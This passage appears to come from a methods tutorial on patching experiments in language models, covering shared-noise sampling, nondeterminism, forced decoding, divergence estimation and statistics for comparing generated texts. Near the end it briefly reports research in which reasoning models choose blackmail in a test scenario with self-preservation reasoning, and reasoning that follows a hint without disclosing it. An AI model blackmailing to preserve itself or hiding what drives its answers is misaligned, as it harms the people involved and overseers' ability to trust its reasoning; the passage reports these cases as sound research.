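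Ravfogel and colleagues reply by appealing to a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In this model, each option has a fixed strength plus independent noise from a common distribution, and the option with the highest total wins. If the strengths are the logits and there are more than two options, only Gumbel noise gives the probabilities that language models use, so anyone who accepts Thurstone's model has to accept Gumbel noise. They acknowledge that other samplers also satisfy counterfactual stability, and they defend their choice as simple and well established.

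The reply is mathematically sound but leaves open why Thurstone's model should apply. If the experimenter generated the text, the sampling code determines the noise model. When that code used Gumbel-max sampling, "what would this program have written with the same noise?" has a definite answer. If a person or an unknown system wrote the text, the noise model is an assumption. Stability is also open to question, because later work cited in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can permit counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

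Many results of a patching experiment, such as the share of patched texts that are polite, correct or in German, are the same with any valid sampler, because the sampler affects only which patched text is paired with which clean text. But the share of texts that the patch changes depends on the sampler. In the ten-token case, an experimenter would report that the patch changed 18% of choices with one sampler and 3.6% with the other.

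### Later uses

Chatzi and colleagues independently developed a similar method that edits the text instead of the network. In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, and they renamed her Maeve in the first sentence. With fresh noise, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it repeated the entire next sentence and diverged later, ending with lovers reuniting, whereas the original ended in regret. They also replaced a random token in answers to 2,000 questions, twice per answer. In both models they tested, the continuations stayed closer to the originals with shared noise than with fresh noise.

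In their study of bias, Llama 3 8B wrote census records for 114 fictional people. The median income was the same for men and women, but when the researchers changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. They measured a direct effect by holding fixed the details between sex and income, such as occupation, and a total effect by letting those details change too. The expected average change would be the same under any noise model, but the share of people whose income fell could differ.

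In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use random noise to improve students' writing while keeping it recognisable. They recover noise that would have led a language model to write the student's text, then replay it with a prompt that asks for a higher or lower score. On a set of school summaries, the rewritten texts scored 0.39 for similarity to the original and 0.67 for agreement with the requested score, compared with 0.31 and 0.33 for prompting a model with examples. Much of the improvement in agreement probably comes from extra training for the task rather than the noise.

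The method multiplies the recovered noise by an adjustable factor to make the new text more or less like the old one. That suits teaching but not a controlled comparison, because multiplying Gumbel noise by a factor has the same effect as changing the temperature. If the patched run used a factor other than 1 and the clean run did not, the two runs would differ in temperature as well as in the patch.

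*Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025) applies shared Gumbel noise to image generation. The method repeatedly revises a draft, and sharing the noise keeps more of the draft stable between revisions.

### When the same seed gives different noise

A seed fixes the order of the random numbers, but what each number is used for depends on the code. Chatzi and colleagues point out that using the same seed isn't enough when a run continues from part of an earlier text. The original run used its first draws to choose words that the new run receives as input, so the new run uses those draws for later words. To solve this, they save the generator's state at every step, which takes 16 integers in PyTorch instead of one noise value for each token in the vocabulary.

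The patched and unpatched runs can also get different random draws in an ordinary patching experiment. If the patched run first uses the generator to create a random control vector, all its later draws come from further along the generator's sequence. If several texts share a batch and the code removes each one when it finishes, a patch that shortens the first text can change the draws for all the others. Deriving a separate seed for each draw from the prompt's number and the token's position avoids both problems.

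Top-p sampling causes trouble even when the noise lines up, because a patch can change which tokens are available. Take three tokens and a top-p of 0.75:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Clean, after the cut-off | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Patched probability | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Patched, after the cut-off | 0.658 | 0 | 0.342 |

The patch moves only 6% of the probability, but the cut-off raises the total variation to 0.375. Every clean run that chose Y must choose another token when patched. A token that enters the candidate set can also have a high noise value that didn't count before, and so displace a token whose probability grew by more. Chatzi and colleagues note that the stability guarantee no longer holds with top-p or top-k sampling (which keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens), though in their tests shared noise still made the texts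 more similar. Some code draws noise only for the tokens that survive the cut-off, so the third noise value may go to different tokens in the clean and patched runs.

### When the texts no longer line up

Shared noise loses most of its meaning once the contexts differ. Suppose the clean run writes "Madrid, a city" and the patched run writes "Madrid, which is a city". The noise that helped select "city" at the fourth position in the clean run helps choose between "is" and its alternatives in the patched run. The noise can't realign the texts because it is tied to token positions, not to content. It may still favour the same common word in both texts at some position, which makes them look slightly more alike without making them comparable.

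Where the runs first diverge, the difference comes from the patch and the noise at that position. Later differences also reflect the text generated in each run since then, and using the same seed doesn't remove that text's influence.

### Different texts at temperature zero

Even without random sampling, repeated runs may not give the same text. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which describes a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

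All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the model gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and the other differences came later.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ comes out as 0, because rounding drops the 0.1 from the first sum, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1. The software divides its sums among a graphics processor's parallel cores differently for different batch sizes, and on a shared server the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. A common explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines shows that this isn't the reason here, because repeating a forward pass with exactly the same batch gives identical results.

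The handling of the cache can also change the order of additions. Suppose the software adds up attention in blocks of 32 tokens. It uses four blocks for 128 tokens processed together. If 80 of those tokens are in the cache and 48 are new, and it handles the two groups separately, it uses three blocks for the first group and two for the second. A cache that grew during decoding may therefore differ slightly from one computed from the finished text in a single pass. Experiments that recompute a cache, such as the proposed test for steered conversations, have to allow for this difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies the number and version of the graphics processors as further causes of numerical differences.

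Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 texts then came out identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time an 8-billion-parameter model took to generate 1,000 short texts from 26 seconds to 42.

Like greedy decoding, shared-noise sampling is vulnerable to rounding, which can reverse the order of two tokens whose totals are almost equal. It therefore needs the same precautions: one batch size for both conditions, and a null patch that uses the same seeds as the real patch.

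### When shared noise makes a comparison more precise

Shared noise can also reduce the number of texts an experiment needs. Let $X$ be a patched text's score and $Y$ the score of the clean text paired with it. The variance of their difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y).$$

For a given prompt, the covariance between the two runs' outcomes is zero if the runs use independent noise. If they share noise, and it tends to make both texts succeed or both fail, the covariance is positive and the difference between the outcomes varies less, but its average stays the same.

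Suppose the clean model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and the patched model 70%. With independent noise, the variance of the difference between their scores is $0.24+0.21=0.45$. In the best case with shared noise, the patch keeps every correct answer correct and changes 10% of all answers from wrong to right. The covariance is then 0.18 and the variance of the difference falls to 0.09, so a fifth as many pairs give the same precision. Much of this gain comes from pairs that never diverge, because identical texts have identical scores.

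Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured the gain from shared noise by comparing different models on multiple-choice questions. For Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, shared noise reduced the number of samples needed by 40% on computer science questions. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models. When the models were very different, their scores were almost uncorrelated and shared noise did not reduce the number of samples needed. By analogy, shared noise should help most with narrow patches that leave the probabilities nearly unchanged at most steps, and less with long texts, which have more chances to diverge before reaching an answer.

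Shared noise can also make a comparison less precise. Suppose the noise at one position favours "No" in both runs, but the texts have already diverged so that "No" is correct in one and wrong in the other. The scores then tend to move in opposite directions, which makes their covariance negative and increases the variance of their difference. *Cord* (2026), a paper on models that fill in tokens in varying orders, proves that sharing noise never increases the variance when the experimenter draws both conditions at random from the same set of settings. This result is an average over such pairs, so it doesn't guarantee the same for a particular patch and its clean run. The experimenter can check a particular pair by estimating the covariance from a small pilot sample.

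If the experimenter counts how often each text in a pair is better, shared noise changes the result as well as its precision. In the example with 60% and 70%, independent noise makes the patched answer better in 28% of pairs and the clean answer better in 18%. With ideally shared noise, the figures are 10% and 0%. The gap is ten percentage points both times, but the patched model's win rate is almost three times as high with independent noise.

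The choice between independent and shared noise can affect how models rank. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge six Llama models' answers to 500 questions. The full 8-billion-parameter model tied for first with its compressed 8-bit version when the noise was independent, but came first alone when the noise was shared. A win rate for a patch is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states whether the paired texts shared their noise.

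## What does forcing both runs through the same tokens measure?

Shared random numbers keep the clean and patched texts together only until the patch changes a token. Forced decoding keeps them together throughout, because both runs read a text that the experimenter has chosen, whatever they would have written themselves. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a prompt and a text to follow it.
2. Feed both to the clean run and save its next-token distribution at each position in the text.
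3. Feed the same tokens to the patched run, apply the patch, and save its distributions.
4. Compare the two distributions at each position, for example by total variation or KL divergence.

In the Spanish example, the text might be "Madrid, a city". The patched run would have generated "Rome", but both runs receive "Madrid", and position 8 holds "a" in both. Any difference between their predictions is therefore a direct effect of the patch. The comparison leaves out how the word "Rome" would have affected the later text.

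A direct effect need not change the text. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of which numbers models prefer, altered the output of one MLP just before the answer. On one held-out prompt, after the model had written the digit "1", the altered cache still shifted the scores for the next digit, but the model wrote 17 in every test.

Forced decoding is much faster than generation because the text is known in advance and the model can process all of it in one pass. The hook then has to select tokens by position, because a single pass has no decode steps with an input length of 1.

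### The choice of text

Suppose a patch makes a model answer in German. The table gives invented probabilities that the next token is German, first when both runs are fed an English answer and then when both are fed a German one.

| Position in the answer | English text, clean | English text, patched | German text, clean | German text, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 1% | 90% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% | 97% | 99% |
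| 3 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 100% |

The first row is the same for both texts because neither run's input includes any of the answer yet. After one English word, the patched model continues in English almost as reliably as the clean one. If the difference stays at one percentage point for the rest of a 100-token answer, the average over all positions is below two points, even though 90% of the patched model's answers are in German when it generates them freely.

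Real models may behave similarly. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) looked at answers in which Llama3-8B switched to the wrong language. Replacing only the first wrong-language token with one from a model that rarely makes this mistake substantially reduced the problem.

The English text is still useful for testing whether the patch continues to make German more likely after the first word. If the patched model gave German a 40% chance at the start of every English sentence, the patch would be affecting more than the choice of first word. Averaging over positions hides this distinction, so it is better to plot the difference at each position.

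Four kinds of text are common, and each answers a different question:

| Text | What the comparison measures | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run's output | The effect on text the model would have written anyway | It misses differences that appear only after the patch has changed the text |
| Patched run's output | The effect in the contexts that the patch leads to | It favours words that the patch made likely |
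| Donor's output | How closely the patched run follows the donor | The donor's words may do much of the work |
| Written reference | The effect on a particular answer | Neither run may be likely to write it |

Loos and Eberle used the donor's output when they extended their cache swap one token at a time. An earlier example is *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), which took greedy answers from models trained to follow instructions and ranked each token by the probability the base model gave it. The two models agreed at most positions. But the base model was reading an answer already begun in the trained model's style, so the agreement doesn't show that it would have answered the same way on its own.

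Two models' predictions can also differ little on average even when the models differ greatly in ability. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The team fed each trained model's solutions to competition maths problems to both that model and the base model. The two models' predictions were almost identical at over 83% of positions for one training method and over 98% for the other.

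The team then let the base model write most of a solution while the trained model chose a small share of the tokens, and accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. When the trained model wrote most of the solution, a similarly small number of the base model's choices lowered accuracy to the base model's level. The team needed this free generation to measure how much the differences found in the forced comparison affected accuracy.

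### From single steps to whole texts

Forced decoding can measure how far apart the two runs' distributions over whole texts are, provided that the texts come from the right run. Let $P_1$ be the patched run's distribution and $P_0$ the clean run's, with the prompt left out. The KL divergence is the average log ratio between the two probabilities, taken over texts from the first distribution:

$$D(P_1\Vert P_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_1}\left[\log\frac{P_1(y)}{P_0(y)}\right].$$

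A text's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so its log ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{P_1(y)}{P_0(y)}=\sum_t\log\frac{P_1(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{P_0(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

Now fix the preceding tokens and average one term of this sum over the patched run's next token. The result is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that step. Averaging over the preceding tokens as well gives the chain rule:

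$$D(P_1\Vert P_0)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P_1}\Big[D\big(P_1(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\Vert\,P_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

To estimate the total, an experimenter samples many texts from the patched run, feeds each one to both runs, adds up the divergences at every step, including the end marker, and averages the sums. The total is in nats if the divergences are computed with natural logarithms.

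In the German example, the choice of language at the first word contributes

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.01}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.99}\approx 3.82\text{ nats}.$$

Suppose the patch also makes the model address the reader informally, but only in German, and that this adds 2 nats over the rest of a German answer. The total divergence is then $3.82+0.9\times 2=5.62$ nats. Averaged over clean texts, the same step-by-step divergences add up to only $3.82+0.01\times 2=3.84$ nats, because 1% of those texts are in German. To use clean texts correctly, the experimenter has to reverse the divergence at each step, which gives $D(P_0\Vert P_1)$, a different quantity.

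We can also average the log ratios of the sampled tokens, but this gives a noisier estimate. At the first word, the log ratio is 4.50 if the patched run starts in German and −2.29 if it starts in English. A small sample can therefore give a negative estimate, although a KL divergence is never negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, instead compute the exact divergence over the vocabulary at every step, which gives 3.82 at the first word every time. They prove that this method is correct on average and that its variance is no higher than that of the simpler method. In tests comparing GPT-2 before and after it was trained to write positive film reviews, the variance was substantially lower.

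Top-p sampling can make the KL divergence infinite, because the patched run may still be able to choose a token that top-p has removed from the clean run's options. The Qwen team used Jensen–Shannon divergence partly because it is always finite. However, it doesn't obey the same chain rule. Its value for two distributions over whole texts can't exceed 0.693, but the sum of its values over 200 steps easily can.

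A total divergence doesn't show which behaviours changed. Suppose the clean model writes "big" and "large" equally often and the patched model always writes "big". Each choice adds $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, so six of them add more than the switch to German does. A very small total is more informative because, by Pinsker's inequality, no behaviour's frequency can change by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the total in nats. For a total of 0.02 nats, the limit is ten percentage points. For 10 nats, it is over 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out.

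### Estimating patched behaviour from clean texts

Forced decoding gives each text's probability under both runs, so it might seem unnecessary to generate patched texts at all. An experimenter could generate $n$ clean texts once and reweight them for every patch:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i b_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{P_1(y_i)}{P_0(y_i)},$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if text $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling. Its average is correct whenever the clean run can produce every relevant text, but a realistic sample may give an answer far from that average.

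In the German example, leaving aside the change in politeness, each German text has a weight of 90 and each English text a weight of about 0.1. A sample of 100 clean texts contains no German ones 37% of the time, which makes the estimate 0%. With one German text, the estimate is 90%, which is correct. With two, which happens 18% of the time, it is 180%.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the necessary sample size is roughly $e^{D(P_1\Vert P_0)}$ when the log ratios of patched texts stay fairly close to their average. A patch that adds 0.05 nats of divergence per token adds 10 nats over 200 tokens, which requires about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, samples. If the log ratios typically vary by 2 nats from their average, the requirement could be from about 3,000 to 160,000. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common way to stabilise the estimate,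 doesn't remove this requirement.

Generating 100 patched texts measures a behaviour's frequency to within about ten percentage points, however large the divergence, so reweighting is worthwhile only for very slight patches. The relevant divergence is an average over patched texts, so a low value along clean texts doesn't guarantee that reweighting will work.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition on the sample size needed for a particular behaviour. The probabilities of the patched texts that show the behaviour are rescaled to add up to 1, and each is divided by the text's clean probability. The sample must be much larger than the ratios that these texts typically have. For German, the ratio is 100, so 100 clean texts are too few, as the estimates of 0% and 180% show.

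### Scoring a whole answer

Forced decoding is easier to interpret when the possible answers are short and known in advance. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) studied how two models that process images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, read the value of a bar in a chart. The answer is a whole number that may take several tokens. If each digit is a token, the first digit can't distinguish 42 from 47.

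The target run reads an altered chart and the donor run reads the original. Niu and colleagues feed each run both correct answers, one for each chart, and add up the log probabilities of each answer's tokens. Let $M$ be the donor answer's total minus the target answer's total. The recovery ratio is

$$R=\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{clean}}}{M_{\text{donor}}-M_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If $M$ is 8 in the donor run, −6 in the clean run and 5 in the patched run, $R$ is $11/14\approx0.79$. A value of 0 means the patch left the preference unchanged, and 1 means it moved the preference all the way to the donor's. The researchers don't limit $R$ to this range, so it rises above 1 when a patch overshoots and falls below 0 when a patch moves the preference in the wrong direction.

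In one test, they made a bar one axis interval taller or shorter. Patching the image tokens around the changed top gave an average recovery of 0.78 for Qwen and 0.94 for InternVL. Patching the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.33 and 0.49, although it covered at least twice as many tokens. The larger effect at the top is therefore unlikely to come from replacing more of the image.

Niu and colleagues used the chart's legend to trace an effect through two positions. They swapped two legend entries, then restored the original legend's states in an early layer, which gave a recovery of 0.97 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. When they also put the altered chart's states back in a deeper layer, at the words in the question that name the data series, recovery fell to 0.54 for Qwen and 0.70 for InternVL. Doing the same at the words for the bar's category reduced recovery by less than 0.04. Part of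 the legend's effect must therefore have passed through the series name.

The models could also combine states from two donors. Suppose a bar shows 20, one donor chart has that bar at 25, and the other has every number on the axis doubled. Inserting the first donor's states for the bar and the second donor's states for the axis should give 50, which is neither donor's answer. When Niu and colleagues compared the scores of the four possible answers, InternVL scored the combined answer highest in 99.6% of cases, and Qwen did so in 90.8%. Qwen's rate rose to 99.6% when both sets of states came from a single chart with both changes.

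These scores don't show what the model would write. A patch could shift the preference strongly from 47 to 42 and still leave 45 as the most likely answer. The problem is much larger for an essay, because no short list of candidate texts covers the ways the model might express the same behaviour.

### Does a model undo a push?

Sun and colleagues used matched tokens for a different purpose: to find out what a cache swap transfers apart from the donor's words. They had turned to the cache because pushing the residual stream towards a persona seemed to have no lasting effect. Their reset ratio compares the change between one token and the next with the size of the push:

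$$r_t=\frac{\lVert h^{\text{before}}_{t+1}-h^{\text{after}}_t\rVert}{\lVert h^{\text{after}}_t-h^{\text{before}}_t\rVert},$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the push at a given token. A ratio near 1, with the change pointing against the push, looks as if the model has cancelled it. But the numerator compares a token that has received the push with a new token that has not received one yet. It equals the length of

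$$(h^{\text{before}}_{t+1}-h^{\text{before}}_t)-\text{push}_t.$$

If the push is much larger than the ordinary difference between neighbouring tokens, the ratio must be close to 1. Suppose the ordinary difference is always 5 units, at right angles to the push. The ratios then come out close to the measured ones:

| Average size of the push | Measured ratio | Ratio expected without any resistance |
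|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 17.8 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 21.8 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 35.5 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

The measurements are therefore weak evidence that the model actively counteracts the push. The test also misses the push's effect on the cache, because only the layers above the push store that effect. *When Every Choice Is Correct* used saved states to confirm that an edit in layer 29 of a 36-layer model (counting from 0) changed keys and values only in layers 30 to 35.

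Sun and colleagues' other tests also suggest that steering one layer can work. In a pilot with one greedy answer per setting, a constant push at layer 28 produced fluent text in the new persona's style at a medium strength, but endless repetition at higher strengths.

### Thirteen edits to a persona's cache

The cache experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The target run's system prompt described Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency room veteran, and the donor's described Priya, an anxious, apologetic coding bootcamp graduate. Both had to explain why a user's sourdough starter had died. After every pass, Sun and colleagues overwrote some or all of the Reyes run's cache with Priya's cache from the same step. They also tried blending the two caches and, separately, rearranging Reyes's own entries without bringing in anything from Priya's.

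For each of the 13 edits, they sampled ten answers of up to 50 tokens and counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp". They also divided the number of different words by the total number of words, a ratio that falls when words are repeated.

| Edit to the Reyes run's cache | Priya phrases per 100 words | Share of different words |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all layers | 24.8 | 0.65 |
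| Replace layers 1–8 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Replace layers 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Replace layers 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| Replace layers 9–12, 13–16 or 17–20 | 0.5, 5.6 or 6.2 | 0.88, 0.84 or 0.77 |
| Blend 25% or 50% of Priya's entries into layers 9–20 | 0.6 or 3.2 | 0.85 or 0.81 |
| Shuffle Reyes's entries, or shift them by 1, 3 or 5 positions | 0.0–0.3 | 0.84–0.88 |

Replacing layers 9–20 transferred many of Priya's phrases with relatively little repetition. Replacing every layer transferred more phrases but led to repetition such as "three months, three months, three months". In a follow-up with three answers of up to 150 tokens, the effect of replacing the middle layers lasted to the end.

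The results come from one model, one question and one pair of personas, chosen because they were unusually far apart in the model's internal states. The phrase count is also a crude measure of persona. Many of Priya's phrases are hesitations, so broken text that repeats "um" would score highly.

The larger problem is that Priya's cache contained an answer Priya had written. The Reyes run could attend to words from that answer, such as "oh no", and repeat them, which would raise the count even if the cache carried nothing else about the persona.

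### The same words in both caches

Sun and colleagues therefore added a control in which both runs processed identical tokens and differed only in their system prompts. At each step, they replaced the Reyes run's entries with the Priya run's entries for the same tokens. They then scored the Reyes run's state in layer 28. The score was positive if that state was closer to the average state for Priya and negative if it was closer to the average for Reyes.

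| Layers replaced | Score with Priya's own words in the cache | Score with identical words |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | −1.38 | −1.09 |
| 9–20 | +3.83 | +3.60 |
| 21–31 | +4.09 | +2.42 |
| All | +3.96 | +2.83 |

The shift towards Priya remained when both runs had the same words, so the donor's words can't be the only cause. They may still explain part of the effect in the later layers, where the score fell by about 40%. The effect on the text shrank more. When the researchers replaced all layers, a stricter count of Priya's phrases fell from 21.8 per 100 words to 3.3.

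That last result is puzzling. A complete cache swap, including the system prompt's entries, would have turned the Reyes run into an ordinary Priya run. Normal Priya text had about 17.5 of these phrases per 100 words, and its share of different words over the first 40 words was 0.85. The edited run's share was only 0.57. The edit may have left the system prompt's entries in place, or the two prompts may have had different lengths, which would put the newest token at the wrong position. Either problem could have damaged the text, so the control is better evidence about the internal states than about the writing.

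### When the intervention affects the fixed text

Sun and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the control. The intervention had influenced the shared words, which makes them "post-treatment". With layers 9–20 replaced, the shared text contained 10.7 Priya phrases per 100 words. Reading apologetic words may move a model's state towards Priya even without an edited cache, so the score of +3.60 can include an effect of the words as well as of the cache. To separate the two effects, the researchers could feed the finished text to an unedited Reyes run and subtract its score.

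Using patched text also biases the estimate of whether the patch made the text more likely. The log ratio of patched to clean probability averages $D(P_1\Vert P_0)$ over patched texts, which can't be negative, and $-D(P_0\Vert P_1)$ over clean texts, which can't be positive. In the German example, counting only the language of the first word, these averages are 3.82 and −2.22. The same patch appears to make the text more likely in the first case and less likely in the second only because a different run generated the text.

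A different bias arises if the experimenter lets both runs write freely and keeps only the pairs that happen to match. Suppose a patch strongly affects 50 of 100 prompts and has no effect on the other 50. The two runs choose the same first word on only 10% of the affected prompts, but on all of the unaffected ones. The matching pairs then come from 5 affected prompts and 50 unaffected ones. If the patch changes the next prediction by 0.30 on affected prompts, its true average direct effect is 0.15, but the average over matching pairs is only 0.027 because most of the affected prompts have been excluded.

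Selecting cases before the intervention doesn't cause this bias. Niu and colleagues kept only charts that both models could read correctly without a patch. That limits their conclusions to successful readings, but the patch didn't affect which charts they kept.

Forcing the same text on every prompt avoids the selection, but it can create text that the model would almost never write. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) studied how the first word of a model's reasoning affects how long the reasoning is. It replaced "Okay" or "Alright", which tend to begin long answers, with "To" or "First", which usually begin shorter ones, and also made the opposite change. It kept the next 50 to 200 tokens fixed before letting the model continue freely. Those tokens came after the original opening, so they may fit the new one poorly, and the unusual combination could itself change how long the model goes on reasoning.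 One check is to replace "Okay" with "Alright", which disturbs the text in a similar way but should leave the expected length about the same.

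## How can freely written outputs be compared after they diverge?

Forced decoding keeps two runs comparable by fixing the text of both. The alternative is to let both runs generate freely many times and count how often each produces some outcome, such as a correct answer or a reply in German. The difference between the two frequencies estimates the total effect of the patch on that outcome, even when the texts don't line up. It can't show which route carried the effect or at which step. It can also miss changes that cancel out, as when a patch corrects 10% of the answers and spoils another 10%, leaving accuracy unchanged.

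The results can also depend on the rule for counting an outcome. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used a language model to score answers for alignment from 0 to 100 and counted those below 30 as misaligned. For one fine-tuned model, more than four-fifths of the scores were either 20 or 30, so the misalignment rate depended largely on which of these two scores the judge model gave. The average score was a steadier measure.

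### How many texts are enough?

Suppose an outcome occurs in 10% of clean texts and 30% of patched ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}=\frac{7.84\times0.30}{0.04}\approx 59$$

independent texts per condition. With 24 texts per condition, the chance of detecting it is only about 43%. Smaller effects need far more texts, and telling 10% from 15% takes about 680 per condition. Shared noise can reduce these numbers if the paired texts tend to succeed or fail together.

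Texts from the same prompt aren't independent, because they share its topic and difficulty. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, gives the standard correction. With $m$ texts per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of $\rho$, the experimenter divides the total number of texts by

$$1+\rho(m-1).$$

The smallest test set that Loos and Eberle used had 43 prompts with 20 completions each, or 860 texts. If the correlation is 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, and the 860 texts carry as much information as about 128 independent ones. More completions per prompt barely help:

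| Prompts | Texts per prompt | Total texts | Equivalent independent texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 20 | 860 | 128 |
| 43 | 100 | 4,300 | 140 |
| 86 | 10 | 860 | 232 |
| 172 | 5 | 860 | 391 |

The correction applies to a single rate, or to two conditions with different prompts. When both conditions use the same prompts, some of the variation between prompts cancels out. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009) showed in *Design effect in multicenter studies* that clustering in medical trials can increase or reduce statistical power, depending on how the two groups are spread across the centres. If a patch had the same effect on every prompt, running each prompt in both conditions would make the comparison more precise than one between independent texts.

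However, patches rarely have such uniform effects. Suppose a patch raises the rate by 40 percentage points on half of all prompts and does nothing on the other half. The average effect is 20 points, but an estimate from 43 prompts has a margin of error of at least six points, no matter how many texts the experimenter samples from each, because a different set of prompts might have included more on which the patch works.

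### Resampling by prompt

A bootstrap can account for this variation without an estimate of the correlation. The experimenter draws 43 prompts at random from the original 43, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each prompt's clean and patched texts together. They calculate the difference between the two rates, then repeat the procedure, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives the confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing model evaluations, resamples whole groups of texts in this way.

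Resampling individual texts instead of prompts would make the interval too narrow. In one of Nadaf's tests, 5,200 answers came from eight questions, so treating the answers as independent would have greatly exaggerated the evidence. Resampling by prompt doesn't fully solve the problem when there are so few prompts. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups (here, prompts) and notes that with 11 to 20, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate can have one of 8–12%.

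### Branching from a shared opening

Comparing whole texts mixes the effect of a patch with differences in what the model wrote before the patch began. For an intervention at step 40, the experimenter can remove those earlier differences by branching:

1. Let the clean run write up to step 40, then save the text and the cache.
2. Sample many continuations from this point without the patch.
3. Sample equally many from the same text and cache with the patch.
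4. Compare the outcome rates, then repeat with other openings and prompts.

*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this design to test short cues added to a model's reasoning. It compares continuations of the same unfinished text with and without the cue, which separates the cue's effect from differences between lines of reasoning.

Branching can also narrow down when a patch works. In the Myanmar example, a patch just before the city's name might raise the share of correct answers from 45% to 65%, while the same patch just after "Yangon" might change almost no answers. But 1,000 continuations of one opening give a precise estimate only for that opening, so the bootstrap should still resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's openings and continuations together.

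In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used branching to study reasoning models in a scenario where the model could choose blackmail. They kept the reasoning up to a given sentence and sampled the rest 100 times. Removed ideas often came back later in the reasoning, so the researchers resampled repeatedly until an idea no longer appeared. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly affected the decision about blackmail. Statements that set out a plan had a larger effect. A patch that removes a sentence at the branching point may also only delay the idea it expresses, so the experimenter should check the whole continuation.

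Macar and colleagues also developed a version that shows how an effect builds up over the text. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, gave the same model the first few sentences of each piece, and sampled 100 answers. As they included more sentences, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence causing most of the change.

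The experimenter can also cut off patched texts at several points and have the clean model finish them. This shows how many patched tokens are enough to produce the effect through the text alone. If the outcome still occurs at the clean rate after 200 patched tokens, the effect depends on the altered cache, continued patching, or later words in the patched text.

### What different controls rule out

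A higher rate under the patch could have several causes, and each of these controls tests a different one:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Null patch with the same seeds | The patching code changes the text |
| New samples without a patch | The model would often have produced the outcome anyway |
| Donor from an unrelated prompt | Any realistic donor state would have the same effect |
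| Random change of equal size | Any disturbance of that size would have the same effect |

The null patch should reproduce the clean text exactly. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), a model given its own stored keys scored 0.665, the same as its normal score. Replacing each key with the most similar of 6,000 keys the model had computed in other contexts reduced the score to zero. Because the null patch worked, faulty insertion code is unlikely to explain the drop to zero.

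Unpatched samples have to use the same prompts and decoding settings as the patched ones. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steers models towards choosing a different software tool. It also reruns its test requests without steering to count how often the model already names the intended tool, since steering has to exceed that rate. When an experiment starts from texts that ended in a false answer, the unpatched samples should continue from the same openings, because those openings may already favour a false answer.

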